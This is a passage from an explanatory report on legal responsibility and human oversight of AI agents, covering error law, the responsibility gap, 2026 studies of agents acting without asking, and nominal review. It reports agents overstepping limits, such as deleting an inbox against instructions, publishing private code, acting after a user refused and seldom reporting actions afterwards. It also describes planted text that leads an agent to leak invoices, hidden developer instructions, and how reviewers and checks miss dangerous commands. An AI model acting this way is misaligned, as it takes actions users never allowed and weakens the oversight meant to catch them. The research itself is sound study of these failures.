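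Section 10 deals with errors. It does not give a general right to undo what an AI agent has done, though people could easily mistake it for one. One part lets an individual escape the effect of "an error made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent" of someone else, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also notify the other side promptly on discovering the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning or destroying anything received, and not have benefited from it.

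Suppose a customer on the furniture maker's website types 11 chairs when she wants one, and the site takes the order without a confirmation page. She can get out of the purchase. If the site had shown her the total and asked her to confirm, she could not use this rule and would have to rely on the general law of mistake. So here an unused chance to correct an error does count against a person, whether or not she read the page.

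The rule doesn't help the furniture maker with its hinges, because its own agent made the error and no individual mistyped anything. According to the drafters' comments, a mistake by an electronic agent is a system error, which falls under the law of mistake unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors. If they had, the section favours whichever side followed the procedure. Suppose Cobb and the furniture maker agree that each will check a summary of every order. If the furniture maker's agent sends the wrong quantity, and only Cobb skips a check that would have caught it, the furniture maker can avoid the effect of the error.

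Courts have also held companies to what their software told customers. Desai and Riedl cite Air Canada, which was held liable after its customer service chatbot promised a passenger a price the airline didn't want to offer. They also describe the founder of an online business who honoured the wrong prices his AI system had quoted. He may have had no legal choice, but he also acted as a ratifying principal does, by accepting a decision after learning what it was.

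### When no one seems to be to blame

These rules mostly determine who pays. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it is harder to assign blame when machines learn. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict everything it will do, and its operator may be unable to intervene. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes no one is responsible in the traditional sense.

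The strict instruction without a day to cancel comes close to his description. Suppose the agent had read 20,000 certificates correctly, and no reasonable test would have revealed the flaw that made it misread Cobb's. Then the developer could not have foreseen the error, and the manager could not have caught it. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in the law of civil wrongs, where the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. It proposes separating cases where the system drifts on its own from cases where a person uses it purely as a tool or plans jointly with it. Ordinary law on defective products would still cover the pure tools.

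Several philosophers deny that a responsibility gap exists, or that it has to. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argued that whether anyone is responsible for what machines do depends on arrangements people make, not just on the technology's complexity. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), argued that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can be responsible for the deaths it causes, even without controlling it in detail. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argued that responsibility takes several forms, and that people can still hold someone answerable when one form is missing.

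These replies are convincing about many irreversible acts, because somebody usually decided to do without a reviewer. If the furniture maker gave up the day it had to cancel to save $50 on each order, it can answer for that choice. But the choice may have been sensible. The agent had made no mistakes in 20,000 tries and the hinges are cheap to replace, so checking every order might have cost more than it saved. If so, nobody is to blame for the one bad order, just as nobody may be to blame when a careful driver skids on ice. It would be worse if nobody had to pay for the bad order or explain it. For this sort of reason, Garcia-Godinez treats the duty to compensate as separate from blame.

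In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for keeping a human responsible for what an autonomous system does. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for those actions.

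On this view, a company can have meaningful control over an agent whose decisions are final, because neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. A purchasing agent that reliably rejects unsafe suppliers, run by a manager who knows its weaknesses, could satisfy both conditions even if the company didn't have a day to cancel each order. Having a manager approve every order might not satisfy either condition if the manager just clicks "approve" without understanding what the agent checks.

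However, reliability over thousands of orders doesn't correct the one that goes wrong. Meaningful control makes it fair to hold the manager responsible for the order to Cobb, but she can't reverse it, just as the patent Director couldn't reverse patent judges' decisions before 2021.

### Developers and platforms

So far the agent has made an honest mistake, but its developer may have wanted it to choose Cobb. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer can use instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers who share their revenue with the developer. Treating the order as simply the furniture maker's decision would then be misleading, since the agent was partly working for someone else. Human agents owe their principals a duty of loyalty that forbids this, and Desai and Riedl argue that developers should train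 AI agents to follow a similar duty.

A loose instruction makes this kind of disloyalty harder to detect. An order to Cobb looks proper if the manager said "any supplier you like", but if the manager asked for the cheapest certified supplier, the same order visibly breaks the rule and someone may ask why.

Even without bad faith, several firms may have contributed to a mistake. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine how the European Union's AI Act divides duties among the company that provides a model, the one that builds a system on it and the one that uses the system. They argue that agents widen the gaps between what these companies know, and that requiring the companies to disclose information to one another doesn't solve fragmented responsibility. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran office vending machines. A version at the *Wall Street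 Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The loss could have come from a weakness in the model, poor controls around it or the choice to let it give things away, and each could be a different company's fault.

None of those companies necessarily decides whether an action is reversible. Desai and Riedl emphasise that an agent can buy something online only if the seller cooperates, usually through an interface the seller designs. Cobb decides whether its interface accepts cancellations, just as Railway decided which deletions its customers could undo.

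Causation alone can't determine how much of the $8,000 loss each party should pay, because each failure was necessary for all of it. The furniture maker would have lost nothing if the agent had read the certificate correctly, or if Cobb had held the order for a day and the manager had checked it. It seems fairer to ask who knew about the danger and who could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. A day's delay might cost Cobb very little on standard hinges and much more on a rush order. A furniture maker that demanded immediate production would have little basis for complaining that it had no time to cancel.

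For human slips, section 10 already puts the risk on the party whose machine gave the individual no chance to correct the error, which encourages sellers to add a confirmation page. Legislators could extend the rule to errors by a customer's AI agent, although sellers would bear the cost of mistakes by software they neither chose nor tested. For now, who bears these losses depends largely on contracts. Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service for AI agents to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms usually do, so the customer may have little claim against the developer. But a seller cannot disclaim section 10's protection for a person who types 11 chairs instead of one, because the Act does not let the parties vary it by agreement.

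## How often do AI agents take consequential actions without asking?

These questions of responsibility matter more if agents often act without asking. Researchers published several measurements in 2026, but they measured three different things: agents exceeding their authority, failing to ask when they should have, and doing something irreversible. An agent can do any one of these without the others.

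| What happens | Exceeds its authority | Fails to ask | Acts irreversibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks which meetings clash, and the agent moves one | Yes | Yes | No |
| A user asks for a tidier folder, and the agent permanently deletes a thumbnail | Arguably not | Yes | Yes |
| An agent asks to move a file, the user refuses, and it moves the file anyway | Yes | No | No |
| A user reads and approves an email, and the agent sends it | No | No | Yes |

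The first two columns concern whether the agent kept to its standards, and the last concerns whether anyone can still overrule it. A high rate of overstepping therefore doesn't mean that agents often had the final say, and principals want many irreversible actions.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs research on AI safety and alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her email. It started deleting her inbox anyway. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), and she had to run to her computer. She called it a "rookie mistake", because she had tried the agent on a small test inbox and then used it on her much larger real one.

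A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches the limit, the agent's software summarizes the earlier part. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), Yue attributed the deletions to a summary that dropped her instruction to wait for approval. She wasn't sure this was the full explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find and might have missed something.

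Yue had most of what a reviewer needs, since she noticed the deletions as they happened and knew they were wrong, but she couldn't stop them from where she was. Her checkpoint was also weaker than it looked, because it was only an instruction to wait. An agent can break that standard, as the agent at PocketOS broke its rules.

Accounts differ on how much Yue lost. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes an attempt to delete emails, while a speaker quoted by Ahmed said the agent deleted the entire inbox. Ahmed doesn't mention whether Yue could restore the emails, so the case is a clearer example of failing to ask than of a final decision. It also can't show how common such failures are, because that requires counting the times when nothing went wrong.

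### Exceeding authority in one run out of five

Zhang and colleagues tried to count both. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and built 286 test tasks from them. Each task has an instruction, a description of what counts as finishing, and a list of specific actions the user did not authorise. In one task, a user wants to know why some code won't compile and lets the agent consult an online forum. An agent found the right fix but also published the user's sensitive code in a forum reply.

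The researchers tested four models, each at a low and a high reasoning setting, in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent). Each of the 24 configurations attempted every task once, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents did something on the unauthorised list in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. Overall, it was nearly the same at the low reasoning setting (19.3%) as at the high one (19.1%). Another AI model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with it on 97.

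Zhang and colleagues' tasks can be used to compare agents, but not to estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Their results therefore don't support their statement that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. Every task is based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and every task contains some pressure that might lead an agent to do so again. In some tasks, as in Yue's inbox, a mass of ordinary material obscures a limit that the user set early on. In 118 of the tasks, the pressure is a malicious text that a third party has planted.

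The test may also miss some unauthorised actions. It counts only those that the researchers listed in advance, and it stops each run after about five minutes, so it would not catch an agent that forgets a limit after hours of work.

Agents in the test were not clearly more careful when overstepping would cause harm. In 91 pairs of tasks, the unauthorised action would directly cause harm in one version but not in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs with the harm and 20.8% of runs without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In another 87 pairs, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious text (17.6%).

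Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped their authority in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. Asking may not explain the difference, because the tasks that prompt questions may differ from the others in ways that also affect overstepping. The researchers instructed the simulated user to refuse any unauthorised action that an agent proposed, so agents that asked and still overstepped had mostly asked about something else, asked too late or ignored the answer.

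None of these rates measures whether an action was final. The unauthorised actions range from posting confidential code in public, which no one can fully take back, to adding a reaction to the user's own proposed code change, which the user can remove.

### One instruction, two kinds of deletion

*DelegationBench* mainly tests whether models fail to ask before acting, but it also varies whether the action is reversible. It contains 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model must choose whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Ten models judged every scenario five times. Three computer science students also labelled the scenarios, and at least two of them agreed on 149.

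Most of the scenarios come in matched pairs that differ in one feature. There are 48 core pairs, 12 for each of four features: whether the user asked for the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, and whether other people will see it. In one pair, the agent moves the thumbnail to the Trash in one scenario and deletes it permanently in the other.

Models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points depending on the model. The two models with the smallest drops, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, became less likely to act in only five and four of the 12 pairs, respectively. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed.

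### Why a keyword rule scored so well

The common way to grade such judgments is to count how often a model agrees with people. To show why that can mislead, the *DelegationBench* paper includes a rule that involves no understanding. The rule is to request information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact. If it contains none, the rule is to ask for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the user's instruction, and otherwise to act.

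This rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, while the models' behaviour shifted in the intended direction in 22 to 34 of them.

The two results are compatible because a rule can match many labels without distinguishing between the two versions of a pair. The students' majority labels were split almost evenly between acting (69) and asking (71), so a rule that roughly separates risky-sounding scenarios from harmless ones will match many of them. But the rule usually gives both versions of a pair the same label because they share most of their words.

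Suppose people would let an agent move the thumbnail to the Trash but would want it to ask before deleting it permanently. A rule of always asking is right about one version and wrong about the other, so it scores 50% even though it ignores the distinction. If people give both versions the same label, a rule that gives the same answer every time can score 100%. The students often gave both versions the same label. In 8 of the 12 pairs that varied whether the user had requested the action, most students still chose to act when the user hadn't requested it. The keyword rule could hardly distinguish the versions in those 12 pairs anyway, because they differ only in the instruction and the rule checks for risky words everywhere else.

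The rule can't be fairly compared with the models, because its author wrote it after looking at the scenarios. But it does show that an agent could score well on agreement and still treat a permanent deletion the same as moving something to the Trash. Reacting to the difference isn't enough either, since a model can notice that a deletion is permanent and still make the wrong choice.

### Saying "ask" and then acting

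Judged against the students, all but one model erred more by acting than by holding back. The models chose to act in 20.2% to 58.8% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19.4% to 29.0% of the cases where the students would have acted. The students are an unreliable standard, though, because any one of them agreed with the other two on only about three-quarters of the scenarios.

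These figures come from models judging an action that someone else proposed. *DelegationBench* also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and every model asked the user less often than it had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.2% to 15.8%. A model's judgments about when to ask are therefore a poor guide to how often it will ask. The agents could always ask, but the prompt no longer showed them a proposed action or mentioned permission. The test can't separate the effects of these changes, so it doesn't explain the drop.

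Explicit rules helped a great deal. When a written policy determined whether to act or ask, the three models tested this way chose correctly between 97.3% and 100% of the time. This is encouraging for principals who write clear rules, but the tests were short and the rule was still in the model's context. Yue says her agent no longer had its rule in context.

An agent that doesn't ask first can at least tell the user afterwards. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that agents acted more often when the action was reversible, but seldom told the user. In one version of the test, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Telling the user afterwards helps most when the action is reversible, because the user can still undo it. When the action was an irreversible cancellation, the model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned that there had been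 another match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through.

### What students minded

These tests depend on a view of when an agent should ask. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied what users want. Twenty computer science undergraduates completed five tasks with OpenClaw and, after each task, rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions.

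In one task, students had the agent write and send an email to a professor, and it sent the email without showing it to them first. Their ratings of how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 on this task, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 on the others. Their trust ratings averaged 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part, though most thought the email was adequate or good. The researchers call it "delegation regret" when users regret something an agent did competently on their behalf.

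The agent had arguably not exceeded its authority, since sending the email was part of the task. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should have reviewed it first. The students may have been upset because they had lost the final say. They were much calmer about a task the researchers considered riskier, in which the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit. The agent only named the file, and the student could check it before submitting.

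The study is weaker evidence that people mind unauthorised actions more than wrong output. The email task was also rated the least successful (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), so weaker output may explain some of the lost trust. The agent did fairly well on every task, so the students had no badly wrong answer to compare with the unauthorised email. The claim rests mostly on the students' written comments.

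The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether irreversibility or the outside reader mattered more, because the email was irreversible and also went to an outside reader. If the outside reader mattered, the models in *DelegationBench* largely failed to account for this factor, since whether other people would see the result barely changed how often they acted.

### Complaints on Reddit

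User complaints are another source of evidence about real use. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities where people discuss AI agents. An AI classifier found 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user didn't expect. Some posts described several problems, so there were 6,623 reported failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories.

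Of these failures, 276 (4.2%) were "under-escalation", where the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking. "Over-escalation", where the agent asked when it should have proceeded, made up 81 (1.2%). In another 7.5%, agents did work outside the task. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that agents kept running without making progress.

These are shares of reported failures, so they don't show that agents fail to ask in 4.2% of tasks, or that they fail to ask more than three times as often as they ask too much. People are more likely to post about an agent that wiped a folder than about one that asked for an unnecessary confirmation. In a follow-up survey, 73 experienced users rated over-escalation among the least serious failures. The researchers don't claim that the posts measure how common each failure is, and the survey gives reason to doubt it, since how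 often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many of the surveyed users had experienced it.

Users' memories aren't much better. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 of the 73 users described a specific one. None mentioned excessive flattery or apology, though 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it said they had experienced it.

People also can't report what they never notice, and the surveyed users considered under-escalation both serious and hard to spot. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of agents damaging files. In the reports that made clear whether the user had noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% were still unaware. The true share of unaware users is probably higher, because damage that nobody notices goes unreported.

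### Irreversible actions in real use

Companies that run the models can observe more of what agents do than researchers can in laboratories or on Reddit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, or individual actions that its customers' agents took through software. It found that 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A human appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of the calls.

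The 0.8% is a share of actions, and an agent may take hundreds of actions in a single task. If a task takes 100 tool calls, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that at least one is irreversible is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain tasks, such as sending out invoices, so the real share of 100-call tasks that include one would be lower than 55%, but it could easily be far higher than 0.8%. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and long coding tasks with many small edits pull the 0.8% figure down.

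Multiplying the 0.8% by the 27% of calls with no apparent human involvement would not reliably estimate how many irreversible actions went unsupervised. Customers may supervise irreversible actions more closely than others, or may leave them to agents that run overnight. The 73% of calls with apparent human involvement is also uncertain. It could be too high because Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls, and Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It could be too low because some customers may review actions in ways that Anthropic can't observe. Anthropic also could not always tell a live system from a test, so some of the actions may not have been real.

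Anthropic (2026) let researchers at Stanford analyse Claude conversations from April and May 2026, and they found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them. This is compatible with the previous usage data, despite the apparent conflict, because the Stanford group counted conversations instead of actions and called a task consequential if it affected other people or was hard to undo. Someone who asks for advice on a contract may be delegating a consequential task, but Claude takes no irreversible action by answering.

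Anthropic also looked at why its coding agent, Claude Code, stops work to consult the user. Of these stops, 35% were to offer a choice of approaches and 11% were to get approval before an action. These figures show that the agent sometimes asks for permission, but not how often it failed to ask when it should have. To measure that, researchers would need a random sample of real tasks, a record of which irreversible actions the user had approved, and the user's view of which ones should have waited for approval.

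Even closely involved users may not make the decision that determines whether an action can be undone. In another analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. For example, a user may decide to clean up a folder, but whether the files go to the Trash or are permanently deleted usually depends on the command.

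## When does a human checkpoint amount to review?

Even an agent that asks before every action can make the final decision in practice. Suppose the furniture maker now requires its purchasing manager to approve each order and payment before the agent sends it. She gets 400 requests a day on top of her other work, each a single line with two buttons. She approves them all, including another order to Cobb, whose certificate is still expired. She formally made the decision, but the agent chose Cobb, and the order would have gone there even if nobody had asked her.

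Review is nominal when a person formally approves each action but would let a bad request through. Approving everything isn't enough to show that review is nominal, since a manager who carefully reads 400 good orders should approve all 400. She doesn't have to step in often for her review to be real, either. The U.S. Supreme Court let superiors leave a power of review unused, as long as they could use it.

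She might fail to stop the order for different reasons. If the request didn't mention the certificate and she had no way to look it up, she couldn't have caught the mistake, so the agent's choice was factually final. If she could have opened the certificate with one click, she could have stopped the order, and the agent's choice stood only because she habitually doesn't check.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

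Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many of them approve by reflex. The figure by itself is weak evidence of that, because most requests are probably harmless. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and someone who approves by reflex approves 100%, so the approval rate barely distinguishes the two.

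Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to refuse. But they may reject a plan just because they want something different, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they overlook dangerous commands.

A better test is to show people a dangerous request and see whether they refuse it. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

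Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also had no work of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Even if ordinary users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems, where the 11% that its check missed could matter a great deal.

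### Too many requests, too little time

The drop from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve because they have approved so much. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is tired and used to approving, so a malicious one is more likely to get through. Requesting approval for everything can therefore be less safe than requesting it less often. This result comes from a model of a reviewer, not from watching real ones, and it depends on how fast people tire.

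Even a tireless reviewer can run out of time. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people who saw a full record of what the agent had done took a median of 38.6 seconds per request. At that pace, 500 requests would take more than five hours.

Fewer requests don't necessarily make people more careful, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

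One group was asked about every action and approved 40.3% of the seven excessive ones. For a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and asked about the other 10, and people approved 46.1% of the seven. A third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. This group saw only 10.9 requests on average, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions it was asked about.

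The third group's figure isn't directly comparable, because people saw an excessive action only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone. And approving an excessive action isn't always a mistake, since a user is free to accept help she didn't request. Most people in every group, for example, let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But people in all three groups reported a high degree of control, and their ratings didn't reliably differ, so we can't infer much about what a reviewer approves from how much control she feels she has.

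### Records that reviewers can't use

Some requests leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *DelegationBench* and similar tests check whether an agent asks, but the question may not help the reviewer decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files (some reports involved both). A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

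A request can also be accurate and still mislead. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A malicious note hidden in a document leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, and the file's name looks normal. To see the problem, a reviewer would have to know what went into the file several steps earlier.

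To find out what helps, the researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
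| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but it took longer to read. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe, a far higher share than a purchasing manager would see, which probably kept them suspicious.

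Coding agents often give the reviewer a passing test, which looks like proof that the code works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers short tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In some tasks the fault was silent, meaning that the code still passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions, but the programmers fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

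The programmers spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the fault and 5.8 when they didn't. Repairing a fault also takes time, so this doesn't prove that longer review finds more faults. Programmers who had just seen the agent's code fail fixed 12 of 24 silent faults in the next task. If a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a single success can make people less careful again.

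Experienced developers describe similar habits. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them, mostly from one large technology company, and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is often a sensible way to save time, but it replaces the developer's own review with tests that the agent may have written.

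### When refusing is pointless

A reviewer may understand a request perfectly and still have no real choice. Suppose the manager notices Cobb's expired certificate at four in the afternoon. The factory will run out of hinges in the morning, the agent has proposed no other supplier, and the company judges her by how many orders she clears. She can press "reject", but that would stop production and count against her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the principle that overriding the system should not harm the reviewer's career.

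The request may also come too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) notes that agents that work without input at each step leave users fewer chances to intervene before an action takes effect. If the agent pays Cobb a nonrefundable deposit before asking the manager to confirm the order, she can still refuse the hinges but can't undo the payment. If the agent changes the quantity after she approves, nobody has approved the order that Cobb receives. Hossain and colleagues recommend a fresh check whenever the details change.

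Being able to interrupt an agent doesn't by itself amount to review. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Summer Yue watched her agent delete her email and couldn't stop it from her phone.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that these problems reinforce one another. The paper reviews earlier research and takes a position, but reports no new experiment. In their account, a user has to pursue her own goal while following the agent's plan, judging each step and foreseeing its consequences, all faster than she can read. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion, especially if they see it before they have formed a view. After many routine approvals, they rely on quick judgments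 and don't easily switch to careful thought when a request needs it.

The longer-term part of the argument comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work that kept operators skilled and leaves them the rare emergencies, which demand the most skill. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who has stopped writing code gradually loses the ability to judge the agent's code.

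The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training may favour agents that write such summaries, even if nobody intends it. These summaries then make it even easier to approve without reading. The paper presents this as a risk and has no measurements of the full loop.

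The evidence that attention fades within a session is fairly good, since it includes Anthropic's experiment. The evidence that reviewing agents erodes skill over months is weaker, because much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers who often used agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent faults than those who seldom did, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest effect. In the same study, advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the silent faults and beginners fixed 16.7%, so if working with agents does erode skill, review will probably suffer.

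Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and employers. Developers can design the screen so that the reviewer records her own view before seeing the agent's, or states what evidence would change her mind. Employers can enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They can also choose reviewers who know the subject and gain nothing from approving, and drop any targets that penalize careful reading. Many of these measures don't depend on a reviewer noticing that she is tired.

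The paper answers several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The authors reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The authors agree that these help, but point out that the same overloaded people have to read them. Hossain and colleagues' results partly support both sides, since the best screen cut unsafe approvals by more than half but still let many through.

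A harder objection is that a company could replace human approval of most actions with an automated check, as Anthropic does by default. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their tools, but for properties that don't need human judgment. If the check catches far more dangerous commands than people do, an employer needs a good reason to spend money on making people more alert. One reason is that the check and the agent may make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer. In Anthropic's experiment, though, people stopped only 6 commands that the check had let through.

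### The credit score that was already a decision

In European law, people's rights can depend on how much human involvement there was in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

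Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" had long worried lawyers. If any human step were enough, a company could escape the rule by having someone approve decisions without reviewing them. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities therefore called for more than a token gesture. The person involved should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

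*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the EU's Court of Justice, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after getting a poor report from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, and argued that it merely supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

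The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court was also concerned that, if only the lender's action counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender usually couldn't. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the Court sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption allowed such scoring. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

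This reasoning applies well to nominal review, because the Court asked what determined the outcome rather than who formally issued it. Suppose an agent ranks job applicants, and a recruiter rejects everyone below a certain rank without reading their applications. On the Court's approach, the ranking may well be the decision, even though the recruiter formally issues the rejections.

The ruling is harder to apply when a good reviewer checks a good agent, because constant agreement, like Claude Code's approval rate, doesn't show that nobody is reading. The Court didn't need to say how much agreement is too much. People also don't always defer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Megan Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who changed their decisions when they received a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old practice.

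Article 22 also covers only a small part of what agents do. It protects individuals from decisions about them, so it doesn't apply when an agent deletes a company's files or orders hinges. A right to human intervention may also be of little use after an irreversible decision. A rejected applicant can have someone reconsider her case, but by then the company may have hired somebody else.

According to Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, German administrative law instead lets an authority fully automate a measure only if a statute allows it and the measure involves no discretion or margin of assessment. In Dworkin's terms, the rule keeps humans in charge of decisions that need judgment or leave a free choice, whether or not anyone can reverse them. It would let a system like the agent in the shared folder run alone, because that agent only had to read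 dates.

### Article 14, from December 2027

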